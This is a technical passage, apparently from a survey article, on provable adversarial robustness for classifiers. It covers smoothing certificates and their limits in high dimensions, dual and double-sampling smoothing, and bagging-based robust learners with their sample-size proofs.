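All these certificates apply to the smoothed classifier. In the 2020 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues that introduced tolerance, an auditor must instead estimate the robust loss of a classifier as supplied. The auditor gets random inputs from the user's own data and a fixed number of label queries, and its estimate must be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The auditor knows that the classifier belongs to a class H, but not how the classifier was trained.

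Let H contain the classifiers that split the plane along a straight line. If the adversary's set U(x) is a diamond, which is a ball in the ℓ1 distance, the auditor needs to query only five points per input, the centre and the four corners. Any line that cuts the diamond puts at least one corner on the opposite side from the centre. The paper calls such a set of points a witness set, because the auditor can tell from its labels whether the classifier changes its label anywhere in U(x). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,060 inputs, or 5,300 queries in total.

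As noted in the first section, no fixed number of queries is enough if the adversary's set is a disc. In the proof, all the data lies at the centre of the disc, with label 1, and the classifier outputs 1 on the centre's side of a line. The robust loss is 1 if the line cuts the disc and 0 if it misses.

An opponent can answer the auditor's queries before choosing a line. The opponent considers only lines tangent to the disc, so each line corresponds to a point on the circle. A query outside the disc splits the circle into two arcs. If the line touches one of them, the query lies beyond the line and has label 0; otherwise it has label 1. A query inside the disc always has label 1. The opponent always gives an answer that leaves some arc of possible lines.

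When the auditor stops, the opponent picks from the remaining arc a line that passes through none of the queried points. Moving this line very slightly inward makes it cut the disc, and moving it very slightly outward makes it miss the disc. Neither move changes the answer to any query, but the robust loss is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the auditor's conclusion is wrong for one of the two lines.

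The 2020 paper proves this for auditors that make no random choices and leaves those that do to future work. A similar argument covers them. If we choose the touching point at random and then move the line inward or outward by a tiny distance with equal probability, an auditor can tell the two cases apart only by querying a point in the thin strip between the two lines. With a fixed number of queries, the chance of doing so tends to zero as the strip narrows, so the auditor can do little better than guess.

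With tolerance, the auditor's estimate only has to lie between the robust loss on U minus ε and the robust loss on V plus ε. For γ = 0.1, the eight-cornered polygon from the first section and its centre are enough, and the audit takes 9,540 queries. For γ = 0.01, the polygon needs 23 corners. The number of corners grows as 1/√γ, so reducing the tolerance tenfold roughly triples the number of queries.

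Tolerance does not help with some classes. Suppose each hypothesis labels a single point of the plane 1 and every other point 0. This class has VC dimension 1, but an auditor with a finite number of queries cannot determine whether the point labeled 1 lies inside U(x) or outside V(x).

Smoothing the classifier makes the exceptional point irrelevant, and the stability lemma then gives an audit that works for any base classifier h. The auditor takes labelled examples, draws n random points from each V(x), and counts an example as a failure if h mislabels any of them. If h is right on all of V(x), the example never counts as a failure. If h̄ is wrong anywhere in U(x), h is wrong on at least a fraction ρ/2 of V(x), so the sample almost certainly includes a point that h mislabels. The failure rate therefore lies between the robust loss of h̄ on U and the robust loss of h on V, up to sampling error.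 In the plane with γ = 1, drawing 52 points for each of 1,060 examples, or roughly 55,000 queries, is enough for an error of about 0.05.

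## What happens to smoothing in high dimension?

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. In that many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, because volume is proportional to the 3,072nd power of the radius. Shrinking the radius by 0.1% removes 95% of the volume. A smoothing ball therefore contains almost none of the reference ball unless their radii are nearly equal. Two smoothing balls of the same size barely overlap unless their centres nearly coincide.

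### One calculation at 3,072 dimensions

When γ = 1, the volume ratio ρ is about 10^(−925), compared with 1/4 in the plane. For ρ to reach 1/4 here, γ would have to be about 2,200. If the adversary can move an image by 0.1, the smoothing ball then needs a radius of about 220, which is four times the distance between the all-black image and the all-white one. Almost every point in such a ball is pure noise, from which no base classifier could recover the label.

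The overlap certificate, which uses only the vote at x, fails more slowly. Ettedgui and colleagues give an exact formula for the share of volume that two balls of radius s have in common when their centres are a distance δ apart. For large d it is close to

2 · (1 − Φ(δ√d / (2s))).

At d = 3,072, two balls of radius s share half their volume when their centers are 0.024s apart, but only 0.6% when the centers are 0.1s apart and about three parts in a hundred million at 0.2s. So even a unanimous vote over the ball guarantees the label only within 0.024s of the input.

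The previous section compared three certificates in up to 100 dimensions, each with 100,000 agreeing points. In 3,072 dimensions, the certified radius is 0.003 smoothing radii for sampling V(x), 0.024 for the overlap certificate, and 0.069 for the Gaussian certificate.

How bad these numbers are depends on what is held fixed as d grows. If the smoothing radius s is fixed, the noise in each pixel gets weaker and all three distances shrink. If the noise in each pixel keeps a standard deviation σ, the total length of the noise grows as σ√d, and so does the smoothing radius. The overlap and Gaussian certificates then reach about 1.35σ and 3.81σ in any high dimension, while the distance obtained by sampling V(x) still falls as 1/√d. Some statements of the "curse of dimensionality" fix the total length of the noise and others fix its strength per pixel, so they seem to conflict more than they do.

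### Upper limits on the certified radius

Kumar and colleagues asked how large a radius any certificate could prove using only the vote shares of the two leading labels at x. Their argument for independent noise uses a base classifier that compares the sum of the pixel intensities with a threshold. Independent noise in d pixels partly cancels, so it changes the sum by only about σ√d. An adversary who raises every pixel by ε changes the sum by εd. A change of about σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to flip the vote.

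The table gives the resulting limits for two labels, where p is the winning label's share of the vote. For comparison, the first row gives the radius that the Gaussian certificate achieves.

| Noise | Distance | Radius | At d = 3,072 and p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (achieved) | ℓ∞ | σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√d | 0.042σ |
| Symmetric, continuous, independent and identical in every pixel | ℓ∞ | at most σ/√(2d(1−p)) | 0.13σ |
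| Generalized Gaussian | ℓ∞ | at most 4σ·√(ln(1/(1−p)))/√d | 0.15σ |
| Uniform on a cube | ℓ∞ | below 2√3·σ/d | 0.0011σ |
| Uniform on a cube | ℓ2 | below 2√3·σ/√d | 0.063σ |

The generalized Gaussian family has a density proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q) in each pixel and includes Laplace noise (q = 1) and Gaussian noise (q = 2). Replacing Gaussian noise with another member of this family can improve the ℓ∞ radius by at most a constant factor, even as p approaches 1. Uniform noise on a cube is much worse, and the limit on its radius applies even when the vote is unanimous.

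Kumar and colleagues also prove a limit of 2b/d, in any of these distances, for uniform noise on an ℓ1 ball of radius b. Here b bounds the sum of the changes to all pixels, so the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation σ of only about 1.4b/d. Both the limit and σ shrink in proportion to 1/d, so the limit per unit of σ doesn't shrink as d grows.

The ℓ∞ limits are prohibitive for large images. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 coordinates, so a change of 8/255 in every coordinate amounts to an ℓ2 distance of 12.2. Certifying that distance with 100,000 noisy copies would require Gaussian noise with a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. For a 3,072-coordinate image, a σ of 0.46 is enough to certify the same change per coordinate.

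Two other papers from 2020 reached similar conclusions. Ettedgui and colleagues summarize *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues, as showing that certifying such images takes noise strong enough to make the classifier trivial. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, by Yang, Duan and colleagues, generalized Kumar and colleagues' limit.

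None of this limits Gaussian smoothing against ℓ2 perturbations, where the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) doesn't contain d. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues addressed that case in *Completing the Picture* (2021). Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate their bound for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin:

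certified ℓ2 radius < (5/√d) · (radius of the ball that holds a share p of the noise),

apart from a negligible correction to p. Xia and colleagues describe this as a decline at the rate 1/√d, and they plot it with σ = 1/√d, which keeps the total length of the noise near 1. With a fixed σ, the ball that holds the noise has a radius of about σ√d, and the two factors of √d cancel. At p = 0.99 and d = 3,072 the bound is then about 5.1σ, compared with the 2.3σ that the Gaussian certificate achieves. The bound rules out large gains from a better-shaped noise, but not a constant ℓ2 radius.

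Whether to hold σ constant as d grows is an empirical question. Cohen and colleagues argued that a larger image can tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. If σ could grow as √d without reducing the top class's share of the vote, the ℓ∞ radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. At a fixed σ, the base classifier became more accurate at higher resolution, by enough to offset the factor 1/√d in some of the tests. But between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the ℓ2 radius hardly increased, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. People use high-resolution images for harder tasks, which need the extra information that would otherwise help the classifier tolerate noise.

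### Certificates that use more information

All these limits assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares under the smoothing noise, so Ettedgui and colleagues attribute the limits to the certification method and not to smoothing itself. Their method, described earlier, probes the classifier with additional noise distributions. It needs exponentially many in general, but prior knowledge can reduce the number drastically. If the decision boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a given point, the vote shares over two concentric balls determine the cone's angle, and with it the exact worst-case vote. They did not implement the method, and fitting the worst-case classifier to many measurements remains a hard optimization problem.

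In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) implemented a certificate with one additional distribution. They measure the true label's share under the smoothing noise and again under a truncated version that keeps only the noise within distance T of x. They then look for the worst classifier that fits both measurements. If errors are rare close to x, the second measurement excludes the classifiers that would otherwise make the certificate small.

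Their main theorem assumes that the base classifier is right on all of the ball of radius T, except on a set of volume zero, and that this ball holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. In high dimension T is then about σ√d. For sufficiently large d, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

0.02·σ·√d.

The bound grows with d, so the corresponding ℓ∞ radius stays constant. The bound is 1.1σ for 3,072 coordinates and 7.8σ for 150,528, if those dimensions are large enough for the theorem to apply.

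The theorem requires non-Gaussian smoothing noise. In high dimension, the length of ordinary Gaussian noise is almost always within a few σ of σ√d, so the noise lies in a thin shell. A modest move by the adversary pushes most of that shell out of the error-free ball. Li and colleagues multiply the Gaussian density by a large negative power of the distance from x, which spreads the lengths out and puts much more of the noise near x. They prove that, under their assumption, no certificate can grow in proportion to √d without this change.

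But the assumption is very strong. By the stability lemma, if h has no errors of positive volume within T, a vote over a very small ball is correct at every point up to almost T, about fifty times the radius in the theorem. The premise is hard to establish, because even a sample of 100,000 points with no errors is consistent, at the usual confidence level, with an error share of 0.007%. For a classifier known only to that precision, Li and colleagues have no formula for the growth rate and rely on numerical calculations and experiments. They report larger radii than the standard certificate's with 100,000 samples, and radii that increase with d with 200,000 to 800,000.

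### Smoothing two halves of an image

Xia and colleagues reduce the dimension instead. Their dual smoothing splits each 2-by-2 block of pixels into its two diagonals, giving two half-images with d/2 coordinates each. Each half-image has its own Gaussian noise and classifier, and the final prediction is the label with the largest sum of the two vote shares.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the winning label's shares on the two halves. To flip the result, the adversary must change the halves by distances that add up to at least σ·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The halves have no pixels in common, so the total ℓ2 change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two distances, and it is smallest when they are equal. The certified radius is therefore

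(σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both shares equal p, this radius is √2 times the ordinary Gaussian radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 1.64 instead of 1.16.

The factor √2 does not depend on d, so dual smoothing improves the constant but not the rate. Each classifier also receives only half of the pixels, which can offset the gain. Suppose every pixel in one half has an identical partner in the other. A classifier that receives the whole image can average each pair, so it tolerates √2 times as much noise with the same vote share, and its certified radius is also √2 times as large. On such an image, dual smoothing has no advantage in principle. Any gain on real images has to come from how real classifiers are trained and how well they use the redundancy.

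With standard noise training, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 76.2% to 83.4%.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) later introduced a different method with almost the same name, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. It chooses a separate noise level σ for each image, because a small σ gives the best accuracy at small radii but large radii require a large σ. They prove that the Gaussian certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and its own certificate guarantees that the choice stays the same nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Images no longer have to share one compromise value of σ, but the same limit still applies to each image in terms of its own σ.

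### Class regions that shrink

A high-dimensional vote can also change correct labels. Suppose that d = 3,072, the correct label is 1 inside a ball of radius R = 10 and 0 everywhere else, and the base classifier h makes no errors. Gaussian noise added to the centre has a length of about σ√d ≈ 55σ, with very little variation. If 55σ is below 10, practically every noisy copy lands inside the ball and the centre keeps label 1. If it is above 10, practically every copy lands outside, and the smoothed classifier gives the centre label 0, even though the nearest point with that correct label is 10 away.

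When noise is added to a point at distance a from the centre, it is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the centre, so the noisy copy lies about √(a² + σ²d) from the centre. The region where label 1 wins therefore shrinks from a ball of radius R to one of radius about √(R² − σ²d).

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Radius of the region with label 1 after smoothing | Radius certified at the centre with 100,000 copies |
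|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.175 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.19 | 10.5 | none | none |

Adding noise raises the certified radius at first, but too much noise eliminates the region it was meant to protect. In every row, the certified radius is also far smaller than the radius within which the label is actually stable. At σ = 0.05, the label at the centre is stable out to 9.6, but the Gaussian certificate guarantees only 0.19.

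A uniform vote over a ball of radius s behaves the same way, with s in place of σ√d. For s = 1, the region's radius shrinks only from 10 to 9.95, while the overlap certificate at the centre covers a distance of just 0.024. A small smoothing ball therefore changes the region very little here, but a certificate that uses only the ball's vote can guarantee a stable label only over a very short distance.

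*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) proves that with two labels, a ball-shaped region of radius R vanishes once σ exceeds R·√(2/d). For R = 10 this is 0.26, an upper bound on the actual threshold of 0.18. All images with intensities from 0 to 1 lie within √d/2 of the uniform grey image, so a class region inside that ball vanishes when σ is above 0.71, in any dimension.

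Unbounded regions can shrink too. With two labels, a region that fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space retreats from the tip of the cone by a distance proportional to σ. A half-space doesn't shrink, because smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged.

Yet Cohen and colleagues obtained useful classifiers with σ = 1, above the threshold of 0.71. They trained their base classifiers on noisy images, which extends each class region well beyond the original images. When Mohapatra and colleagues applied smoothing with σ = 0.25 to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without noise, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy, although the best class reached 72%.

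Noise training helps some classes more than others. With σ = 0.12 in both training and smoothing, the CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. With σ = 1, it was right on 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the lowest class accuracy somewhat, but with 50 copies and σ = 0.5, the lowest class accuracy fell to zero. Average accuracy can therefore fail to show that a smoothed classifier gets nearly every image in one class wrong. The average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero, peaked at 0.51 for σ = 0.5 and fell to 0.32 for σ = 3.

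### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent competitor to smoothing is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a network whose output can't change faster than its input. If the winning score has a large enough lead, no perturbation below a computable size can change the label. This certificate is deterministic and needs no votes or sampling. Earlier networks of this kind did poorly on ImageNet, and LipNeXt improves on them by scaling to two billion parameters.

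The table compares its results with older smoothing results, all for ℓ2 perturbations. Each row is a single classifier.

| Classifier | Data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2026, with synthetic training images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
| LipNeXt, 2026, trained for a small radius | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
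| LipNeXt, 2026, trained for a large radius | ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |
| Dual smoothing, 2024 | ImageNet | 59.2% | 44.1% at 1 |
| Gaussian smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 57% | 37% at 1 |

At radius 1 on ImageNet, the 2019 smoothing result is still well ahead of the 2026 deterministic one. The smoothing figures come from about 500 images each, so they could be off by about four points, but the gap is much wider. However, the smoothing guarantee can fail with a small probability, and it requires 100,000 evaluations of the network per image.

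Sun and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier smoothing methods that adapt the noise to each image. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains were 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Choosing the noise level increases the computation needed for a prediction by about 60%.

The highest recent percentages are for the ℓ1 distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* uses uniform noise and reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier uniform-noise method. An ℓ1 radius of 3 guarantees protection against every ℓ2 perturbation only up to 3/√3072, or about 0.05, so it is not comparable to an ℓ2 radius of 3. The new method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linearized model.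 Unless the certificate accounts for the error of that approximation, it is an estimate of the radius and not a guarantee in the sense of Cohen and colleagues.

Sampling takes enough computation to explain why people look for such shortcuts. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet test images, with 100,000 copies of each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates the predictions on held-out data so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability.

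## Is a vote over nearby inputs still needed when a vote over hypotheses suffices?

A learner no longer needs smoothing to keep its sample size small. When Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner proposed tolerant learning in 2023, the best general guarantee without tolerance was the one that Montasser and colleagues had proved in 2019 for their compression scheme. In the realizable setting, that scheme needs

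m = O( (v·v*/ε)·log(v·v*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε )

examples. The dual VC dimension v* can be exponential in v, so for v = 10 the product v·v* can reach 20,470. Some classes fare much better. For linear classifiers, v* is of order v, and the product grows only as v².

In August 2026, Montasser proved that O((v + log(1/δ))/ε) examples are enough for every class and every choice of perturbation sets U(x). Hanneke and Shaeiri found the same bound independently with a different algorithm, and published it in September together with an optimal bound for the agnostic setting. The sets don't have to be balls, and the space doesn't need a distance or a measure. The bounds are optimal up to constants because ordinary learning is the special case where each U(x) contains only x.

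The competing hypothesis only has to be right on U(x), so these guarantees imply the tolerant ones and can be much stronger. In the first section's two-point example, with data at −1 and 1, the tolerant guarantee was a robust loss of 1/2 + ε. The new guarantee is ε, because the threshold at 0 has zero robust loss on U.

### Bagging robust hypotheses

Both algorithms use bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. Here the learner is RERM, run with the actual perturbation sets U.

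Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, *binomial bagging*, runs RERM on every subset of the training sample. At each input, it returns the majority label of the 2^m resulting hypotheses. Picking one of these subsets at random is the same as keeping each example with probability 1/2. Montasser's version draws its examples with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.

The earlier example with 1,000 widely separated balls shows why bagging helps. One run of RERM on 100 examples may return a hypothesis that is wrong at one point in each of the 900 or more unseen balls, and a run on half of those examples may return one that is wrong in about 950. But runs that see different balls return different hypotheses, and no two hypotheses in the class mislabel the same input, so the majority vote is right everywhere.

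### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a similar result for every class. Given m examples on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors, they run binomial bagging m times, leaving out a different example i each time. A run fails if its vote is wrong anywhere on U(xᵢ). The number of failures, q, is at most 60v, however large m is.

For each failure, we fix one point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) where the vote is wrong. We then consider the hypothesis that RERM returns for each of the 2^m subsets of the full sample.

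1. Half of the subsets omit example i, and their hypotheses are the ones that voted. The vote was wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of these hypotheses are wrong there. That is at least a quarter of all 2^m.
2. The average hypothesis is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q fixed points. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets give a hypothesis that is wrong at q/5 or more of them. If fewer did, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5), which equals q/4.
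3. By Sauer's lemma, H can label the q points in at most (eq/v)^v ways, if q is at least v. The subsets from step 2 therefore produce at most that many patterns of errors, and some pattern comes from at least 2^m / (16·(eq/v)^v) of them.
4. If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a hypothesis that is right on all of U(xᵢ), including zᵢ. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit each example at whose point the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 such examples, which leaves at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets.

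Steps 3 and 4 together give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. The inequality already fails at q = 60v, since 2^12 = 4,096 is more than 16 times 60e ≈ 163.

The calculation does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets. The proof fixes one bad point for each failure, so only q points matter, even if each U(xᵢ) is infinite. RERM-and-smooth, by contrast, needs a bound that covers every possible harmful error in V(x), so its sample size contains log(1/ρ).

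A new example is no more likely to be a failure than any of the training examples. With m training examples, the expected robust loss is therefore at most 60v/(m+1). When v = 10, this bound is about 5% with 12,000 examples.

To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the procedure on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Montasser uses a similar step and gives its constants. Combining those constants with the counting argument gives about 55,000 examples for v = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

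### From 2^m runs to about v*

Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is infeasible, so a practical version picks some at random. The sampled vote must be close to the full vote at every input simultaneously, because the adversary will look for an input where it is not. Each input divides the hypotheses into those that output 1 and those that output 0. The VC dimension of this collection of divisions is v*, so by the usual sampling bounds, on the order of v* runs are enough.

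Hanneke and Shaeiri need order v* + log(m/δ) runs for each of the 3m/4 values of t. Montasser chooses t at random for each run, which reduces the total to order v* + log(1/δ). The 2019 scheme needed order m^v calls, and its boosting rounds had to run in sequence, whereas bagging runs can be done in parallel.

Sampling makes the constants worse. The full vote must now have a margin, so the proof counts an example as a failure once a quarter of the hypotheses trained without it are wrong at some point. The same calculation then gives about 230,000 examples instead of 55,000. That is more than the earlier figures for RERM-and-smooth, which reached 150,000 in a hundred dimensions with γ = 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions and the same γ, the figure for RERM-and-smooth rises to 4.3 million, while the figure for bagging stays at 230,000. These figures depend on how tight each proof is, and real problems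 may need far fewer examples.

### The agnostic setting

When every hypothesis makes some robust errors, a plain majority vote can have about twice the robust loss of the best hypothesis. Suppose the best hypothesis in H has a robust loss of 10%. The proof then limits the share of wrong votes at the worst point of U(x), averaged over the examples, to about 10%. A majority vote fails on an example once the share for that example reaches one half, so it could fail on about 20% of the examples.

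Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of votes for label 1 as a score between 0 and 1, and use held-out data to choose the cutoff above which the classifier outputs 1. If the share of wrong votes at the worst point of U(x) is 30%, only 30% of the possible cutoffs misclassify that example. So the robust loss averaged over all cutoffs is about 10%, and at least one cutoff has a loss no higher than this average.

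If L is the lowest robust loss in H, the resulting classifier has a robust loss of at most

L + C·( √(L·(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m ),

where C is a constant. In the worst case this requires order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, as ordinary agnostic learning does. When L is close to zero, the excess loss shrinks almost as fast as in the realizable setting. Montasser's agnostic bound, which comes from the boosting reduction of 2019, has an extra factor of log² m under the square root.

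### What each vote can correct

Smoothing takes a vote of one hypothesis over many inputs near z, while bagging takes a vote of many hypotheses on z itself. In both cases, the adversary must choose z before a random draw. Ashtiani and colleagues describe smoothing in terms of an adversary who chooses a point that then moves at random within W(z). Montasser shows that an adversary who sees the trained hypothesis before choosing z can keep succeeding however large the sample is. If the adversary must choose z before the hypothesis is trained on a random sample, the chance of success falls roughly as v/m. Neither paper compares the two results, so the comparison here is an inference.

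The two votes correct different errors. The vote over nearby inputs (smoothing) removes errors confined to thin regions of the input space, while the vote over hypotheses (bagging) removes errors that change from one training subset to another.

Suppose H contains a single hypothesis, which is wrong at one isolated point in every U(x). Every run of RERM returns it, so bagging has a robust loss of 1. This doesn't violate the theorem, because no hypothesis in H does better. Smoothing the same hypothesis gives a robust loss of 0.

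The reverse happens in the earlier high-dimensional construction where RERM-and-smooth fails. Each hypothesis is wrong on regions large enough to decide a smoothing vote, but different hypotheses are wrong on disjoint regions, so a vote among several of them is right everywhere.

### Why fewer than v* calls can fail

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove that a vote among three runs of ERM is optimal in ordinary learning, but Montasser proves that no fixed number of runs is enough for robust learning. For every v and every sample size m, there are classes with VC dimension v and v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 such that any learner making at most v* − 1 calls to RERM has a robust loss above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on one of them, although some hypothesis in that class has zero robust loss.

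The case v = 1, where v* is 3, shows how this works. Each input the adversary can use has a hidden label b and a hidden list of at most one hypothesis. A hypothesis on the list gives the input the label opposite to b, and all the others give it b. The adversary may replace an example only with inputs whose b is the example's true label.

Suppose the learner has made two calls and received h₁ and h₂. Consider two inputs:

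- Input A has b = 1 and lists h₁.
- Input B has b = 0 and lists h₂.

On both inputs, h₁ outputs 0 and h₂ outputs 1. The learner therefore can't tell A from B, although the right label is 1 for A and 0 for B. A third hypothesis solves the problem, because a list contains at most one of the three and the other two give the right label. For larger v, a list can contain up to 2^v − 1 hypotheses, so guaranteeing a correct majority takes 2^(v+1) − 1 different hypotheses.

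The lower bound applies to learners that know H only through the answers of RERM. A learner that could evaluate every hypothesis in this class could find b without any calls to RERM or any examples, because b is the label that most hypotheses give. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the construction.

### Why one call is enough with tolerance

RERM-and-smooth makes a single call, which does not contradict the lower bound because the class constructed for that bound depends on m. For v = 1, the class contains 3000^(m+1) hypotheses, and a typical perturbation set has nearly as many inputs. Montasser does not discuss how the two results fit together.

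No distance is defined between these inputs, so a tolerant learner has no natural smoothing set. The theorem for RERM-and-smooth still applies if we let V(x) = U(x) and W(z) = {z}. Smoothing then changes nothing, and ρ = 1/|V(x)|. The sample bound contains the factor log(1/ρ), which here is about 8(m+1), so one call would need more than the m examples available.

If the class stays fixed while the sample grows, one RERM call is eventually enough. Montasser, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that a single call succeeds with about v·log(k)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, when each U(x) has at most k points. This is consistent with the lower bound, which gives a bad class for each sample size but no single class that is bad at every sample size.

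For Euclidean balls, d and γ determine ρ before anyone collects data, so the perturbation sets can't grow with m. A learner can then make one call with a sample size that grows with d, or about v* calls to avoid that growth.

### Calls to an ordinary learner

TPaS also makes a single call, and its oracle can be any ordinary learner. In 2020, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro asked in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* how many such calls a learner needs without tolerance. When each example has at most k perturbations, their method uses order (log m + log k)² + log(1/δ) calls. It boosts the ordinary learner until the combined classifier fits every perturbation of the chosen examples, then boosts the resulting classifiers again. The sample size doesn't depend on k.

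They also construct cases that require at least log k / log(2/ε) calls, even with as many as k⁹/8 examples. For k = 10^15 and ε = 0.05, that is at least ten calls.

This bound is compatible with TPaS if ε is the error allowed to the ordinary learner in each call, which appears to be the intended meaning. With k perturbations and no smoothing, ρ is 1/k. TPaS calls the learner only once and needs that call to reach an error well below 1/k, at which point the lower bound allows a single call. TPaS reaches this accuracy by using a much larger sample.

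The table compares the learners in the realizable setting. It omits constants, the terms in δ, and the logarithmic factors for the compression scheme, RERM-and-smooth and the boosted learner. In the last row, v and v* refer to the set of classifiers that the ordinary learner can return.

| Learner | Examples | Calls | Oracle | Structure required | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression scheme, 2019 | v·v*/ε | m^v | RERM for U | none | vote over about v* hypotheses |
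| Bagging, 2026 (Montasser) | v/ε | v* | RERM for U | none | vote over about v* hypotheses |
| RERM-and-smooth | v·log(v/ρ)/ε | 1 | RERM for V | volume ratio ρ > 0 | one smoothed hypothesis |
| TPaS | v/(ρε) | 1 | ordinary learner | volume ratio ρ > 0, random points from V(x) | one smoothed classifier |
| Boosted ordinary learner, 2020 | v·(v*)²/ε | (log m + log k)² | ordinary learner | at most k perturbations per example | vote over votes |

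### What smoothing still offers

A smoothed classifier is easier to store. With v = 10, a bagged classifier may need thousands of hypotheses, and it evaluates all of them for every prediction. RERM-and-smooth stores one hypothesis and evaluates it at about 125 points per prediction, if the vote has a two-to-one margin. The difference is smaller for linear classifiers, where v* is close to v.

For some classes, a single hypothesis can replace the bagged vote. For example, the majority vote of any collection of thresholds on a line is the threshold at their median. Hanneke and Shaeiri extend this to classes with a finite *projection number*, which is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses, some member of H agrees with their majority vote at every point where fewer than 1/k of them disagree with that vote. Such classes have a proper robust learner that needs on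 the order of (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. No proper learner works for the class with the primes, so its projection number must be infinite.

Bagging also depends on solving RERM exactly. Step 4 of the proof fails if a hypothesis can be wrong on a perturbation of an example in its own training subset, as adversarially trained networks often are. The sample bound for RERM-and-smooth also assumes exact RERM, but by the stability lemma, smoothing still corrects any leftover errors that fill less than ρ/2 of V(x). TPaS doesn't use RERM. In high dimension, ρ is too small for either advantage to help much.

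In high dimension, the remaining advantage of a vote over nearby inputs is certification. The bagging theorems bound the average robust loss, but they provide no test of whether an adversary can change the label of a particular input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's Gaussian certificate provides such a test for any base classifier, so a user could smooth a bagged classifier and certify its predictions. With 100,000 noisy copies of the input and 2,000 hypotheses in the vote, one certificate would take 200 million hypothesis evaluations.
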